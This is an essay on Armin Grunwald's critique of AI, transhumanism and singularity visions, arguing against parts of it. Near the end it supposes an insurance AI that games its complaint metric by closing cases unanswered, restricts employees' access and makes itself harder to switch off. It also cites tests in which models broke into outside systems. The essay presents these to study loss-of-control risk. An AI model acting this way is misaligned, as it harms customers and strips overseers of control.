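Grunwald's own profession, technology assessment, is a good test of the comparison argument because he has to say what would be missing if a machine did the work well. He suggests asking ChatGPT about the consequences of gene editing and expects the answer to be better than nonsense. He still regards such an answer as a mere simulation of technology assessment, partly because he thinks AI only extends patterns in old data.

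People also have to work from old data, and the claim that AI can only extend such data has become very hard to defend. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks studying an OpenAI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems that computers cannot solve efficiently even approximately, and Moshkovitz had worked on it since about 2009.

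If the model recombined techniques it had found in old papers, it did something mathematicians also do. If that counts as extending a pattern, then extending patterns doesn't distinguish machines from people. The proof doesn't show that AI can foresee how a technology will affect a society. Specialists can check a proof line by line now, but nobody can check a forecast about gene editing in 2045 until then, whether a person or an AI made it.

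Grunwald's point about participation holds despite such results. He observes that the people a new technology will affect may not yet have heard of it, so no data set can contain their views on it. Taking part also lets a farmer and a patient group meet, argue, and perhaps change their minds. Predicting people's views, however quickly and accurately, therefore cannot replace participation, just as an opinion poll cannot replace an election.

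He also requires a process that others can trace, because the quality of an assessment depends largely on how people arrived at it, and he asks who is supposed to check an AI system's result: "Another AI?" By his own standard, however, an assessment consists of if/then chains, and a reader can examine the link between "if" and "then" whoever wrote it, much as Moshkovitz examined the proof. The reader can't tell from the chains whom the assessors consulted, or which options they dropped and why. An office can record this, along with the questions it put to an AI system and the answers it rejected. Grunwald's requirement therefore rules out ordering a finished report from a chatbot, but it allows AI to do much of the analysis in a study that people organise, sign and open to those affected.

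## Why does Grunwald reject the singularity and transhumanist visions?

When people organise a study and use AI for part of the work, the AI is a means to their ends. Grunwald thinks transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits through technology, reverse this by treating a technically perfect civilisation as the end and human beings as a stage on the way to it. He makes the same complaint about enthusiasts for the singularity, a supposed point at which AI surpasses people and takes over further progress. His fullest criticism of both is *Technische Zukunft des Menschen?* ("A technological future for humans?", Grunwald 2021), which expands his 2019 lecture at the Catholic Academy.

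### Enhancement and replacement

The first story Grunwald examines is about gradual enhancement. It gained attention through a 2002 report from the US National Science Foundation, which held out the prospect of better learning, sharper senses and brain-to-brain communication. Grunwald uses an eye implant to show how healing can turn into enhancement. An engineer who builds one for a blind patient restores a lost function, much as a maker of walking aids does. But the engineer could also add night vision or a zoom, which Grunwald says is technically a tiny step. Other ideas are far more remote, such as backup copies of memories, languages loaded directly into the brain, and minute machines in the blood that halt ageing by repairing every sign of decay.

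Grunwald sees no fundamental ethical problem with enhancement as long as people give informed consent, can fit the technology into their own lives, and keep control of themselves. He objects when somebody interprets individual enhancements as the start of a transition to a technological civilisation that humanity has a mission to bring about. On that view, enhancement becomes a duty. Transhumanists often appeal to Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who teaches that the human being is something to be overcome and will one day look as laughable as an ape.

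In the second story, AI and robots replace people, so there is no point in enhancing people. Its tellers correctly observe that digital systems already do many things better than people, and conclude that these systems will soon do everything better, and eventually perfectly. The digital teacher and judge belong to this story, as does a digital doctor who surpasses any human experience. In the end a global superintelligence runs the world, and people are extras or carry out its orders. The enthusiasts Grunwald has in mind welcome this. In the lecture, he describes their attitude as passing the baton of history to "our digital children". He objects that anyone who claims to know the purpose of history claims the viewpoint of an all-knowing god.

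That is a good objection to celebrating such a future, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast is right. Machines could outperform people at nearly every measurable task without being perfect, and Grunwald himself thinks this is possible. Someone can expect it to happen without believing that history was heading there or that people should be glad about it.

### From means to salvation

Grunwald calls the result techno-eschatology. Eschatology is religious teaching about the last things, such as death, judgement and redemption. He points out that enthusiasts describe algorithms as all-knowing, just and incorruptible, which are traditional attributes of God. "Ubiquitous computing", the engineering project of filling everyday surroundings with networked sensors, has a name that recalls *ubiquitas*, the medieval theologians' word for God's power to act everywhere at once. Companies present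 new devices in temple-like halls, with a speaker in the role of the messiah.

He also explains why this appeals to people. They can hope to escape frailty and death without depending on the grace of a god, because they would build paradise themselves. He suspects that these visions fill a vacuum left by declining religion, and notes that few transhumanists belong to a religion. That fits his suspicion but doesn't confirm it, since people who work in technology may be less religious for other reasons. The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, whom Oliver Müller cites in the same volume, provides more direct evidence, though she is only one person. She moved from evangelical Christianity to transhumanism after a spiritual crisis and recognised many religious motifs and promises there.

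A vision can resemble religion and still come true, just as a laboratory may find a cure that patients have prayed for. In *Immanente Religion*, their introduction to a volume on technology and religion, Maasen and Atwood observe that people now routinely suspect new technologies of being religions, and that the comparison serves to evaluate the technology. Calling a vision a "salvation story" is therefore partly a judgment, and Grunwald needs other arguments to support it.

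Grunwald's faith may influence his rejection of these visions, but people who don't share it can still check his historical argument. He tells Frigo that he is a Christian and that modern history supports the religious conviction that people cannot create paradise. He also insists that technology assessment must follow values that people of any belief can share, and there are no theologians among the researchers at his institute.

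Grunwald also thinks that such visions can be useful. In the title of their chapter for Maasen and Atwood's volume, he and his colleague Christopher Coenen call quasi-religious visions both a challenge and an opportunity for technology assessment. In *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities*, Coenen (2014) had already urged assessors to engage more with transhumanism because it was influencing whole fields of research. The joint chapter compares the transhumanists' rejection of the present with that of the Gnostics, ancient religious groups who rejected the material world. According to the editors' summary, Coenen and Grunwald want to use "thinking in alternatives" to get away from futures that advocates present as the only possible ones.

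For example, someone attracted by the promise to end ageing may mainly want to avoid spending their last five years in a nursing home. Once an assessor learns this, a committee can discuss home care and better housing as well as machines in the bloodstream. Discussing the vision has then helped people say what they want, even if nobody ever builds the machines.

Maasen's own chapter challenges technology assessment as a whole. According to the introduction's summary, she argues that assessors also deal with ultimate matters such as justice without noticing it. They have to overlook this because they can only do their work by treating such matters as problems with solutions. If she is right, Grunwald's field has something in common with the visions it studies. Her criticism is not aimed at him in particular, and it does not affect his specific objections to the visions.

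### Unintended harm

Grunwald argues against a technological paradise mainly from history. For at least two hundred years, technical progress has brought unintended harm, including climate change, the loss of species and the waste of resources. People usually expect better technology to repair the damage. *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung* (Grunwald, 2012) gives the example of Germany's plan to solve its energy problem through efficiency and renewable sources. But the repairs may also have unintended consequences. Anyone who says that progress will end this cycle has to explain how, and Grunwald finds no hint of an explanation in the visions. He adds that no technology has ever been perfect, because machines achieve only part of their purpose, contain systematic errors, and wear out.

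This argument is strong against anyone who promises paradise, but weaker against people who promise less. A drug that gave most people ten more healthy years would have side effects, and might strain pension funds and keep old managers in their jobs, but many people would still want it. Grunwald might well agree, since he tells Frigo that he is "extremely happy" about technological progress and recommends prudent steps that reduce harm and improve life. He and a moderate transhumanist might disagree only about particular steps.

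Some defenders of enhancement do not promise a paradise. One is Tobias Wolfram, whom Hackel and Schöppner (2022) introduce in *Vorwort*, the preface to a volume that also contains an essay by Grunwald on quasi-religious fantasies about AI. Wolfram treats genetic enhancement as a continuation of parents' accepted duty to give their children good qualities, and even as a requirement of justice. This duty does not depend on a goal of history, so the charge of eschatology does not apply. Grunwald would have to rely instead on his condition of consent, which an embryo cannot give. That objection is serious, although parents make many irreversible decisions for children who cannot consent.

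The preface also reports the closest thing to a published objection to Grunwald's approach, from the historian Martina Heßler. She criticises a debate in which people define themselves by comparison with machines. Some conclude that they are inferior, and others list what machines will never be able to do. Heßler finds both sides unproductive and prefers to study how people and technology already work together, as a football referee does with goal-line technology. She doesn't name Grunwald, but he belongs partly to the second group, because his chapter lists love, trust and poetry as areas that technology would destroy. Her criticism counts against that list, but much less against his argument about salvation, because her example doesn't involve any hope of being saved by technology.

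### The people behind the technology

Grunwald next objects to technology determinism, the view that technology develops by its own laws and people can only adapt. He writes in his 2026 article that technology assessment has always rejected this view. He finds traces of it in the public debate, where authors often ask when the machines will take over and no longer whether they will. Determinism also makes algorithms look objective, as if nobody in particular had made them. Grunwald replies that people invent, build and deploy digital technology, mostly in companies and public institutions, and that they follow business strategies, political instructions or military considerations. He considers it baseless to assume that people with interests could produce algorithms free of those interests.

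Writing in Hackel and Schöppner's volume, the sociologist Max Schnetker raises a related objection to one form of enhancement, the proposal to alter people's genes so that they behave more morally and protect the climate. He argues that the proposal attributes a social problem to the defective morals of individuals and so depoliticizes it. In Grunwald's terms, it diverts attention from those who decide how a country produces its energy.

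But the fact that determinism is false doesn't mean that anybody is in control. The head of an AI company may want to slow down but fear that a rival will not. If the heads of all the companies reason this way, they will all speed up, a result that none of them chose, even though no law of technology forces them to and each could have decided otherwise. Grunwald allows for something like this when he grants that technology can force people to adapt. The companies would need an agreement or a law to change course, and it is unclear whether they would get one in time.

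Grunwald supports his objection by claiming that human beings write every line of program code, which is no longer true. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, for much of the work of moving Bun, his set of tools for JavaScript programmers, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Grunwald's claim was already incomplete in 2021, because the behaviour of a neural network depends largely on numbers that a training process adjusts automatically.

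Most of the argument still holds after this correction, because a person set the goal. Willison (2026), in a blog entry also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, quotes Sumner as saying he took on the project because he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes. Anthropic also has an interest in the project. It bought Bun in December 2025, employs Sumner, and gains when its model does impressive work. Grunwald could therefore say that people choose the goals, training and uses of AI, and keep his conclusion that their interests shape the result.

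Grunwald can no longer suggest that people know what they have made. A programmer can usually explain why they wrote a line, but someone who sets a goal doesn't know each step the system will take to achieve it. People could therefore set every goal and still get results that none of them wanted.

### Losing control to something without a will

This also affects Grunwald's reply to Frigo that AI has no will and so can only be as dominant as people let it be. Handing a decision to a machine is harmless only if people can take it back, and a machine without a will might still stop them from doing so.

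The objections that follow, like the one about program code, do not come from a published reply to Grunwald. The first concerns his reading of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The 2021 chapter cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for the "Great Singularity". In the lecture, Grunwald names Bostrom together with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, then says that from the techno-eschatological perspective the end of humanity would be a cause for joy. Kurzweil does look forward to the singularity, but Bostrom's book, subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, treats an AI takeover chiefly as a danger that people must learn to prevent before they build a system capable of it. Bostrom also avoids the word "singularity", partly because of its almost millenarian overtones.

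Hans-Peter Krüger, a severe critic of Bostrom in the same volume as Grunwald, acknowledges that Bostrom raises the unsolved problem of controlling AI, though he thinks Bostrom trusts further self-improvement to solve it. Grunwald has some reason to associate Bostrom with transhumanism. Müller calls Bostrom a pioneer of the movement and quotes his description of human nature as a "half-baked beginning" that people can learn to remould. But Bostrom also fears that AI will destroy humanity, which is compatible with wanting to improve human nature. It is therefore a mistake to place him among those who welcome the replacement of humans, even though he supports enhancing them.

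Grunwald knows that many people fear an AI takeover. In the chapter, he describes a fear that algorithms will develop self-awareness and a will to power. In the lecture, he speaks of digital spirits that people summon with good intentions and cannot get rid of. The spirits allude to Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and forgets the word that stops it. This image fits the problem better than the will to power does, because the broom can flood the house just by continuing to fetch water, without any wish for power. After describing these fears, Grunwald turns to those who welcome the prospect of a takeover, which he says is his focus.

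The argument for loss of control works in the same way. Suppose an insurance company wants satisfied customers, but instructs an AI system only to reduce the number of open complaints. Closing complaints unanswered reduces the number faster than settling them. Employees who reopen cases raise it again, so the system gets a better result if it restricts their access. It also gets a better result if it makes itself harder to switch off, because complaints would pile up without it. If the system can find and carry out such plans faster than the staff can discover them, the staff lose control of it.

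This example does not require consciousness, malice or a will, and nobody in it expects salvation. The system may "just calculate", as Grunwald says, and the staff may still be unable to stop it. The example does not show that such a loss of control is likely, since a real insurer would probably notice the angry customers and restore its employees' access. The danger grows as systems become more capable, have wider access and receive instructions with more gaps. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined tests in which its models, connected to the internet by mistake, broke into real outside systems while pursuing their assigned tasks.

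Grunwald could reply that developers and operators remain responsible, because somebody chose the goal, granted the access and decided that the tests were good enough. This is correct, and it rules out the excuse that "the AI did it". But the people who are to blame may no longer be able to intervene. When a dam breaks, its operator is responsible and the water has no will, but the people in the valley still cannot stop the flood.

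The reply is more useful before anything has gone wrong. Responsible developers can restrict a system's access, keep a reliable way to switch it off, or decide not to build it. Because the outcome depends on these decisions, a warning about loss of control need not involve technology determinism. Such a warning also fits the point Grunwald takes from Jonas, that technology can cause harm even when it works, since the insurer's system does what it was instructed to do. An assessor could examine that system without any view on the singularity, by finding out who can shut it down, how long that takes, and who answers complaints in the meantime.
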